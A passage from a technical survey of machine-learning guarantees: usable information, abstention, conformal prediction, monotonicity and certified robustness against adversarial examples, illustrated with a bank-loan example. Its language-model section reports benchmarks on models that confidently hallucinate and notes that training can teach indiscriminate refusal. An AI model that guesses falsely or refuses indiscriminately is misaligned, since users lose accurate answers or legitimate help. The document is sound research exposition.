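However, the guarantee covers only the long run. The prices could be arbitrary for the first million days and still meet the criterion, so it doesn't ensure a good answer to a question the bank needs settled this afternoon. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing time and may converge very slowly. It is better seen as a definition of good reasoning under limits than as a practical method.

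### Information that a limited observer can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. If an outcome is the parity of ten random bits, those bits contain one full bit of information about it. But a decision tree that checks at most nine of them can't predict the outcome better than a coin toss.

*V-information*, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), measures what a particular family of models V can use. It compares the best model in V that doesn't see the inputs with the best one that does:

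usable information = lowest log loss without the inputs − lowest log loss with them

For those trees and the ten bits, this quantity is zero. It rises to one bit if someone adds a column that counts the ones. In Shannon's theory, processing the inputs cannot add information about the outcome. Processing can increase this measure because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, it makes existing information easier to use.

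The bank can estimate this today by training two models and comparing their losses on held-out loans. *Data Checklist* uses the idea to test datasets, and the bank could likewise check whether postcodes alone give its models usable information about default. However, the measure lacks some convenient properties of Shannon information. For instance, the information in two columns generally doesn't equal the information in one plus what the other adds.

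It also ignores the time needed to find the best model, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out. They instead look for the program that, within a time limit, minimises

length of the program + bits needed to record the data with the program's help

The first part, called *epiplexity*, is the structure that a limited observer can learn from the data. The second part is what still looks random to that observer.

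The bank's three-rule list takes about 24 bits to write down. If it gets 12% of 10,000 outcomes wrong, recording which ones takes about 5,294 more bits. A larger model with an error of 11% would cut that to 4,999 bits, so it would be the better program only if its description were less than 295 bits longer than the list's.

Secure random-number generators show why the time limit matters. One might stretch a 256-bit secret key into a million bits of output. By Shannon's measure, the output contains 256 bits of information, but to any observer who lacks the key and must finish quickly, it looks like nearly a million random bits with almost no structure to learn.

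With more computing power, a learner can also find simpler structure. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells that changes by a simple rule. With little computing power, the networks seemed to learn a growing collection of moving patterns and how they collide. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the steps one at a time did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This was probably because the network had learned the short rule.

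Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. By a stricter estimate, text contained more learnable structure than chess games or small images, and over 99% of the information in the images was random to the network. Chess models trained on games with the final board placed before the moves learned more structure than those trained with the moves first. After further training, both solved puzzles about equally well, but the board-first models were much better at evaluating which side was ahead.

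These results suggest that epiplexity can help people choose training data, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the structure it measures may be irrelevant to that task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses it to measure what a language model can learn from data it generates itself. For now, epiplexity is mainly a tool for measurement. To train on it directly, a network would need a low-compute signal for each batch of data, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the two main ways of estimating epiplexity provides one.

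## Can a learner say when it does not know?

A learner that is allowed to abstain can be much more accurate on the cases it answers, and some methods guarantee that it makes no errors on them. That guarantee requires noise-free data and a hypothesis class that contains the true rule. Few real tables meet both conditions. Methods that guarantee only an average error rate need weaker assumptions. In this section, the learner abstains because of uncertainty in the data, rather than because a search ran out of time, as in the last section.

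### Error against coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining learner by two numbers. One is its coverage, and the other is its error rate on the inputs it covers. Suppose the bank's readable model, which gets 800 of 10,000 applicants wrong, also estimates its own chance of error accurately:

| Chance that the prediction is wrong | Applicants | Expected errors |
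| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 8% | 3,000 | 240 |
| 18% | 1,500 | 270 |
| 38% | 500 | 190 |

At full coverage the error is 8%. If the model abstains on the last group, coverage falls to 95% and the error to 6.4%. At 80% coverage the error is about 4.3%, and at 50% it is 2%. Plotting these pairs gives the curve of error against coverage.

Where to stop on the curve depends on the penalty for abstaining. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, c for an abstention and 0 for a correct prediction. A prediction with a chance r of being wrong then has an average penalty of r, so the learner should abstain whenever r exceeds c. With c = 0.1, the bank's model abstains on the last two groups, and its total penalty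 is 540 (340 for errors and 200 for abstentions), compared with 800 for a model that always predicts.

The same comparison works when errors differ in cost. Suppose a missed default costs $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000, as before, and a review by a loan officer who is always right costs $300. For an applicant with a chance p of defaulting, approval costs 10,000p on average and rejection costs 1,000(1 − p). Approval is cheapest when p is below 3% and rejection when it is above 70%, so the officer should review everyone in between. Real officers make mistakes, however. The model would have got 460 of the 2,000 applicants in the last two groups wrong, or 23%, so passing them to officers reduces errors only if officers get a smaller share wrong.

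Chow's rule assumes that the learner knows the probabilities, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule needs only part of this information. With c = 0.2, it matters whether the chance of default is above 80%, below 20% or in between, but not whether it is 88% or 96%. The bank can therefore train one classifier for each cutoff instead of estimating exact probabilities, which neural networks often do badly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate cutoffs for each class can do better.

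### Predicting only when every consistent model agrees

A model can also give a high-confidence prediction for an applicant who resembles no one in the old table. One way to catch this is to compare the predictions of all the models that fit the data, instead of relying on one model's confidence score.

Suppose, unrealistically, that everyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income defaults and everyone else repays. The bank doesn't know the cutoff. Among its past borrowers, the highest debt-to-income ratio of anyone who repaid is 42%, and the lowest of anyone who defaulted is 55%, so the cutoff lies between them. Every cutoff in that gap predicts "repay" for an applicant at 30% and "default" for one at 60%. At 50%, the prediction depends on the cutoff, so the learner abstains. Because the true cutoff is in the gap, when every cutoff there gives the same prediction, that prediction is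 right, whoever applies.

If new applicants come from the same source as the old ones, the learner rarely has to abstain. A new applicant falls in the gap only if they are closer to the true cutoff than every old borrower on the same side. Among the 10,000 old borrowers and the new applicant, at most two people are the closest on their side, and the new applicant is no more likely than anyone else to be one of them. So the chance of abstaining is at most 2 in 10,001.

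*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption about the source. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner must either predict correctly or output "I don't know", after which it sees the answer. Without noise, each answer seen this way eliminates at least one candidate model, so a learner with N candidates says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. With 100 possible cutoffs, an adversary who raises the debt ratio one point at a time can force all 99. A learner that always predicted with the majority of the remaining cutoffs would make at most six mistakes, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of them.

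For some classes, a learner must abstain far more often than this to avoid all errors. One example is the class of rules that output "yes" only if every condition in some unknown set holds. With 40 conditions to choose from, a learner that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most 41 mistakes, while one that is not may have to abstain about a million times. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind programs that explore. A program that can tell which route lengths it does not know can try those routes, whereas one that trusts its first guess may never find the shortest route.

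El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that all inputs come from a single source. They prove that no strategy that guarantees zero error can have higher coverage than unanimity. With N models and m training rows, the share of abstentions is at most on the order of N/m. This bound is weak when N is large. The bank has 16 million three-rule lists, so it would need well over 16 million loans for the theorem to guarantee any coverage. The ordinary error bound in the introduction depended only on the logarithm of N, which is about 17 here.

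For linear classifiers, which split the borrowers with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, some distributions force coverage to zero. Suppose all borrowers lie on a circle when plotted by income and debt, and all the old ones repaid. A line can cut off any new point on the circle from all the others, so for every new applicant some consistent line predicts "default" and another predicts "repay". But if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as the table grows. The learner can check whether consistent lines disagree without listing them all. It adds the new applicant to the table once as a defaulter and once as a repayer, and abstains if a line can still separate the two outcomes in both cases.

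Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied unanimity to translating questions into database queries. If the learner has the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can get the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second from the first and adding the third, without working out what each word means. To test a new question, it compares two suitably random translations that fit the training data. If they agree, then with probability 1 all translations that fit the data agree.

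On 280 test questions about US geography, this learner answered 59% and made no errors. The best system of the time got 91.1% right, but without a guarantee for any single answer. The lack of errors is encouraging, especially since the data didn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Still, a learner with a true error rate of nearly 2% could also give about 165 answers without a mistake.

### Noise and missing models

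If one borrower with a debt ratio of 70% repaid thanks to an inheritance, no cutoff would fit the table, and the learner would have no consistent models to compare. It can allow for a limited number of wrong outcomes, as Khani and colleagues do, but then more cutoffs are possible. Suppose that any one outcome in the original table may be wrong, and that the next-closest borrowers are a repayer at 36% and a defaulter at 61%. The cutoff can then lie anywhere between those two ratios, and the range where the learner abstains grows from 13 points to 25.

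When chance affects the outcomes, the learner has to estimate rates. Li and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, a coin with an unknown chance of heads. By this formula, a learner would have to abstain 738 times to estimate the default rate for a group of identical applicants to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with once if chance played no part.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) gives a weaker guarantee, that the learner does as well as the best model in the class on the inputs the learner chooses to answer. If the best three-rule list gets 12% of applicants wrong, the learner may repeat many of that list's errors. The strategy also must find the model with the lowest training error, which can take too long, so in practice Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

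If the class of rules a learner considers lacks the true one, the learner can make errors without warning. For example, people with almost no debt might often default because every other lender has already turned them down, but the old table contains none of them. Every cutoff between 42% and 55% still fits the table and predicts that these people will repay. The cutoffs therefore agree on a prediction that would often be wrong.

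### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* promises less, but it works with any model, however bad. Suppose the bank accepts a 10% error rate:

1. It sets aside 199 old loans that the model didn't see in training.
2. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A borrower who repaid, and to whom the model gave a 90% chance of repaying, scores 0.10.
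3. It sorts the scores and takes the 180th smallest as the threshold, because 90% of 199 + 1 is 180. Say this is 0.72.
4. For a new applicant, it keeps every outcome that would score 0.72 or less, which means every outcome to which the model gives at least a 28% chance.

If the model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default, only "repay" remains, and the bank predicts it. If the chance is 40%, both outcomes remain and the bank abstains. (With a threshold below 0.5, neither outcome may remain, and the bank should abstain then too.)

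The method guarantees that the outcomes it keeps will include the true one at least 90% of the time if the 199 loans and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. The new applicant's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, and the method misses the true outcome only if the rank is above 180. A recession breaks this assumption because it makes the new applicant more likely than the old ones to have a high score.

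The 90% is also an average over applicants. If nine in ten applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed, the method can keep the true outcome for 95% of the salaried and just 45% of the self-employed and still average 90%. The bank can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group, if it has enough loans for each. Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee 90% for every applicant. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration loans, so with one particular set of 199, the true rate will usually be between 86% and 94%.

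A bigger problem for abstention is that the 10% error rate counts all applicants, including those for whom the bank kept both outcomes and so couldn't be wrong. If the bank keeps both outcomes for 40% of applicants, all the errors fall among the other 60%, and one in six of the predictions for that group is wrong. A bank that wants to limit the error rate when it predicts a single outcome should measure that rate directly on held-out loans.

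### New inputs of any kind

Unanimity works for any new inputs but can abstain far too often, and conformal prediction fails when the source changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) offers a compromise that covers arbitrary new inputs, whereas the certificates in the next section cover limited alterations. The learner has to see a batch of new inputs, without their outcomes, before it decides where to abstain. This is because an adversary who finds one input that the learner gets wrong can submit it thousands of times, and the repetition is visible only across the batch.

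The Rejectron algorithm first trains a model in the usual way. It then searches the class for a second model that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such models. In the debt example, it would still predict for applicants between 42% and 55% if there were only a few, but it could abstain if there were many.

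For a class with VC dimension d, n training rows and n new inputs, the algorithm limits both the error on the new inputs and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects to about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, both limits are about 3%. Ordinary learning achieves an error of about 0.1% when all the data come from one source and have no noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a loss of this size is unavoidable.

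Noise weakens this guarantee too. If the best model in the class gets 1% of cases wrong, no algorithm can guarantee less than roughly 10% errors and rejections. The true rule also has to stay the same, so the guarantee covers a change in who applies but not a recession that changes who defaults. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. A version of the algorithm rejected mostly capitals and stayed accurate on the letters it accepted. The researchers warn against using the algorithm to make up for unrepresentative training data, because the rejections may then fall mainly on people the data left out.

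### Small trees that pass on the hard cases

When a learner abstains, someone still has to decide the case. The bank can give these cases to a black box that decides them accurately, and an officer can still follow the learner's decisions for most applicants.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) builds small decision trees in which a leaf can output "defer". The learner minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each deferred row and each question in the tree. Deferred rows go to a second small tree, and a black box handles any that this tree also defers. A black box trained only on the deferred rows would overfit them, so the learner also trains it on the other rows, with less weight on those further from the deferred region.

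These are the accuracies on five of the datasets, with boosted trees as the black box:

| Dataset | One small tree | Small trees, at most 25% deferred | Boosted trees alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Bike | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Spambase | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Heloc (home equity loans) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |

On the first three datasets, deferring a quarter of the cases or fewer closes nearly the whole accuracy gap. On Rl, it closes about half. On the loan data, the differences are smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so a lender might as well use the single tree. When the trees could defer about 40% of cases, they came within 2% of the boosted trees' accuracy on all 25 datasets.

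Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use a rule much like Chow's for each leaf. They defer if

black box's errors in the leaf + λ × rows in the leaf < tree's errors in the leaf

where λ is the price of a prediction that nobody can follow. Suppose a leaf holds 400 loans, of which the tree gets 60 wrong and the black box 36. With λ = 0.05, deferring costs 36 + 20 = 56, so the leaf defers. With λ = 0.1 it costs 76, and the tree keeps the leaf.

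They expected this to work best if the learner accounted for deferral while growing the tree. But growing an ordinary CART tree and then making some of its leaves defer did about as well as an exact search. Across 15 datasets, exact search averaged 86.1% accuracy when the tree had to answer at least a quarter of the cases, 85.4% for at least half and 84.1% for at least three quarters. The converted trees were within one percentage point at each level.

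A theorem partly explains this. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and CART finds a tree as good as any that never defers, the converted tree is at most 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the best possible tree. The actual differences were mostly much smaller. Planning ahead did help on an artificial dataset where the black box's accuracy varied a lot, and exact search did better on problems resembling parity.

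Rudin's objection to explaining a black box afterwards doesn't apply to hybrids, because the path through the tree is the actual reason for the prediction, and the "defer" leaves show exactly which applicants' predictions lack such a reason. The approach can work on images if a network first converts the pixels into named features. Schwartz and colleagues matched the accuracy of an existing system of this kind at identifying 200 bird species, while using the tree's prediction in 57% of cases.

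### Language models

Language models can abstain by answering "I don't know", but the usual tests give them little reason to. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. In Chow's terms, such a score penalizes an abstention as much as an error, so c = 1 and a model maximizes its score by never abstaining. The paper also shows that training on text unavoidably produces errors about facts that appear too rarely in it, even if the text contains no mistakes.

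*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no proper answer, such as those with false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on them.

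Models differ greatly in how well they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of invented microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". They did so 66% of the time overall, but the share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. GPT-5 nano did best, narrowly beating the larger GPT-5. This kind of test seems relevant to real questions, because *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones.

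Whether a model abstains also depends on how the request is worded. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models by telling them to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

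Newer models do better on at least one test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on difficult factual questions and penalizes wrong answers. The score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a 2026 edition of its *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44.

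Part of this gain comes from knowing more facts. The benchmark's hallucination rate isolates abstention better. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In the newest results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. But a model can easily get a low rate by declining almost every question. In the earlier edition, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers. The hallucination rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, just as an error rate is informative only alongside coverage.

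*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering "I don't know". The reward, c, is between 0.2 and 0.8 and matches the level of acceptable risk stated in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds c, which is Chow's rule again. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead applies conformal prediction to the outputs of an unchanged model, partly because too much reward for refusing can teach a model to refuse indiscriminately. Any guarantee from conformal prediction still assumes that later questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, which may not hold for a public chatbot because its users can ask anything.

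## What can be promised when inputs differ from the training data?

Most of the guarantees so far, including that of conformal prediction, no longer hold when new inputs come from a different source than the old ones. Some guarantees still hold because they cover less. One is that a higher income never counts against an applicant, and another is that a small change to a picture won't change the label a model gives it. On images, such guarantees still reduce accuracy a lot, and they don't ensure that the original prediction was right.

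### Why learned models offer weak contracts

A programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it works, because its contract guarantees that any list that goes in comes out in order. Programmers can build systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code because they can rely on such contracts without reading the code behind them.

*Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015) compares a sorting routine with an imaginary product that detects 1,000 kinds of object "with less than 1% errors". The sorting routine still sorts data correctly when it is put to an unusual use. The detector's error rate describes only one test set, and it may produce nonsense when given unfamiliar pictures. Bottou therefore said that trained models offer weak contracts. This is hard to avoid, because people turn to learning when they can't write a specification. A programmer can prove that a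 program correctly checks whether a shape is connected, because mathematics defines connectedness exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of what makes a drawing look like a mouse.

The problem gets worse when several learners share a system, because each one changes the data that the others learn from. In Bottou's example, one team chooses recommendations for a web page and includes a few random ones to learn whether users like them. Another team's model chooses the fonts, and it learns to print unpromising recommendations, including the random ones, in small type. Users then ignore the random ones, so the first team wrongly concludes that there is little left to discover. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

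Steinhardt wanted contracts that hold across many input distributions, so that users wouldn't need to know which dataset a model was trained on.

### Higher income never counts against an applicant

One contract of this kind is *monotonicity*, which the introduction illustrated with late payments. For income, it means earning more never raises an applicant's predicted risk of default if nothing else changes. This depends only on the model, so it holds for every applicant, even in a recession.

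Learners can build in the rule that predicted risk never rises with income. When a tree learner splits on income, it rejects any split that gives the higher earners the higher risk. Later splits could still break the rule, so the learner also sets limits for them. If a split at $50,000 gives a risk of 30% below and 20% above, every later leaf on the low-income side must predict at least 25%, and every later leaf on the other side at most 25%. A sum of trees that obey the rule also obeys it. In a generalized additive model, the learner only has to choose an income curve that never rises. In a neural network whose units' outputs never fall as their inputs rise, the learner can reverse the sign of income and forbid negative weights on every path from that input.

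Whether this reduces accuracy depends on whether the rule is true. Say the bank estimates a default rate of 14% for one income bracket and 16% for the next one up. The simplest repair is to give both brackets 15%. If the true rates are 16% and 13%, the repair lowers the total squared error from 13 to 5 (in squared percentage points). If the true rates are 13% and 17%, it raises the error from 2 to 8. When the true rates never rise with income, this kind of repair can't increase the squared error.

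The results I know of are encouraging. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) reported state-of-the-art accuracy with monotone models on practical problems with up to 16 features.

A loss of measured accuracy can be desirable. A rule that asthma never lowers the predicted risk of death would have fixed the pneumonia model, although it would also have lowered the model's accuracy on past patients who had received intensive care.

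A model that gives every applicant the same risk satisfies the contract, and so does one that underestimates every risk in a recession. The contract also covers only cases where income changes and nothing else does. If the table has a column for debts as a share of income, a raise changes both columns, and the bank needs a rule for each.

### Certifying a prediction against small changes

In many trained image networks, a change to the input too small to see can flip the prediction. Inputs altered this way are called *adversarial examples*. A common defence, *adversarial training*, trains the network on such examples. This helps, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how better attacks repeatedly broke defences that had seemed to work. A certificate, by contrast, rules out every attack up to a stated size.

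An invented network with two hidden units shows how the proofs work. Its inputs are income x₁ and debt x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The network predicts repayment if the score is above zero. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3. Could an error of up to 0.05 in each input change the prediction?

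The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the layers. Income lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and debt between 0.35 and 0.45, so h₁ lies between 0.65 and 0.95, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.65 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.05, which proves that the prediction can't change.

With errors of up to 0.1, the same method gives a lower limit of −0.2, so it can't prove that the prediction is safe, even though it is. The method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no applicant has both, because h₁ is lowest when income is low and h₂ is highest when income is high.

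A tighter method limits how steeply the score can change. Each hidden unit is either on or off (stuck at zero). Whichever units are on, changing both inputs by up to ε changes this network's score by at most 3ε. The largest errors that each method can handle are:

| Method | Certifies errors below |
| --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.06 |
| Steepness | 0.10 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

With two hidden units, one can check all four on-off patterns to find the steepest. With 1,000 units there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so Raghunathan and colleagues used a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. They wrote the steepness in terms of products of pairs of variables and put these products in a matrix. They then dropped the requirement that the matrix come from actual values of the variables and kept only some simpler conditions that every such matrix meets. A computer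 can solve the resulting *semidefinite program* efficiently.

The bound on steepness depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers every image. Training can also lower the bound. On handwritten digits, this produced a network with a 4.2% error rate on unaltered images and a proof that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not raise the error rate above 35%. Ordinary networks have long had error rates below 1% on such digits, so the method reduced accuracy even on unaltered images.

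This worked only for networks with one hidden layer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later proposed another relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it in mind.

Loose bounds can be better for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that training against simple intervals has outperformed training against tighter relaxations, because the interval bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

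Another approach is to build a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate as the input changes. The top class's lead over the runner-up then gives a safe distance, within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Computing this distance takes a single run of the network. Without a known limit on the rate, a large lead doesn't guarantee a large safe distance. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a limited rate had a certified distance of about 0.24 around the same image.

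### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* can certify any classifier without looking inside it. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. The noise for each colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the top class, and p is above one half, the output can't change within the distance

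radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

Suppose a flat boundary separates the top class from the rest. If 90% of the noisy copies of an image fall on the top class's side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the image that far towards the boundary ties the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that no other shape of boundary with the same vote lets a shorter move change the output.

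In practice, a program can only estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top class, p is above about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same class, the certified radius is only about 1.23. Larger radii need more noise or more copies, and every certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Smoothing was the first method to give certificates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues used it to reach 49% *certified accuracy* at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the network classified 49% of test images correctly and certified those classifications against changes of up to that size.

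### What certificates cost in 2026

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Good ordinary networks get more than 95% of its test images right. These are recent results for certified networks, the first two from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, and the others from De Palma:

| Change allowed | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
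| --- | --- | --- |
| Total distance of 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, with a larger network and generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Every colour value by 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Every colour value by 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% |

The first two rows cover much smaller changes than the last. A total distance of 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each value by less than one of its 255 steps. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total distance of about 1.74, which is about 12 times as large.

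Requiring proof lowers accuracy even compared with using other defences. De Palma compared the certified networks with adversarially trained ones of the same design. For changes of 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 78.2% ordinary accuracy and withstood a strong set of attacks on 41.6% of images, while the certified one had 55.1% and 36.8%. But a verifier given up to ten minutes per image couldn't certify the adversarially trained network on any of the 500 images tried. The bank, or anyone else choosing between such models, would give up 23 points of ordinary accuracy to get the proof.

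The figures depend partly on what researchers tune for. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that for changes of 8/255, plain interval training is still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy matters most, while newer methods lead on certified accuracy. De Palma also notes that networks with a limited rate of change do better than these methods at 8/255.

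On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter network from Hu and colleagues had 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for a distance of 36/255. A version trained for a distance of 1 had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, which doesn't make it correct. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a cat, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. It also doesn't cover larger changes, such as fog, a rotated camera or a new model of truck.

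The software that issues certificates can have faults too. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found flaws in one certifier's code. In one demonstration, the certifier reported certificates for 98.42% of a set of digits, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded on more than 1.58% of the set. Some certifiers also estimate a network's steepness with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too low and the certified distance too large.

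### What verifiers can handle

A *verifier* tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property, or to find a counterexample. The strongest verifiers use branch and bound, as the optimal-tree learners do. In the two-unit network, the interval and steepness bounds both fail to prove safety for errors of up to 0.15, but a verifier can split the problem into two cases, with h₂ on or off. With h₂ on, the score is x₁ − 0.3, which is at least 0.15. With h₂ off, it is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.05. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete. Each further split can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete for common networks.

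*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound.

The networks included an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 13,000 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification, because some questions about the large classifier let only one pixel change. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their proposers made them small because transformers are hard to verify.

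Verifiers can also check monotonicity. One set of problems came from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The checks cover shifts of 5% to 20% from particular inputs, so they give a weaker guarantee than a model that is monotone everywhere.

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Engineers can state useful properties for a collision-avoidance system with five inputs, but nobody can formally state most of what users want from a language model.

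### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which the two conflict. The right answer is either +1 or −1, and one column of the data matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 columns are almost pure noise. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the answer is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1.

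Averaging the 10,000 weak columns cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker shifts each weak column by 0.06, the columns' small averages change sign and this rule is almost always wrong. A rule that uses only the first column is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The theorem shows that any rule with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

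Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images aren't like this. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, while the usual attacks change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. If classes are that far apart, a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no attack of that size can change its output. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

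Their argument shows that a good rule exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of images. Applying the nearest-class rule would require having every possible picture of a cat. A nearest-neighbour rule that uses only the 50,000 training images gets fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 images right.

More data does help. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of the same network, ordinary accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. Because both rose, at least part of the present loss of accuracy must be avoidable. Removing the rest could take a great deal of computation. Brau and colleagues cite a projection that adversarial training, which gives no certificates, would level off at about 90% accuracy under attack and would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to get there. The best adversarially trained network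 needed about 10²¹ to reach 74%.
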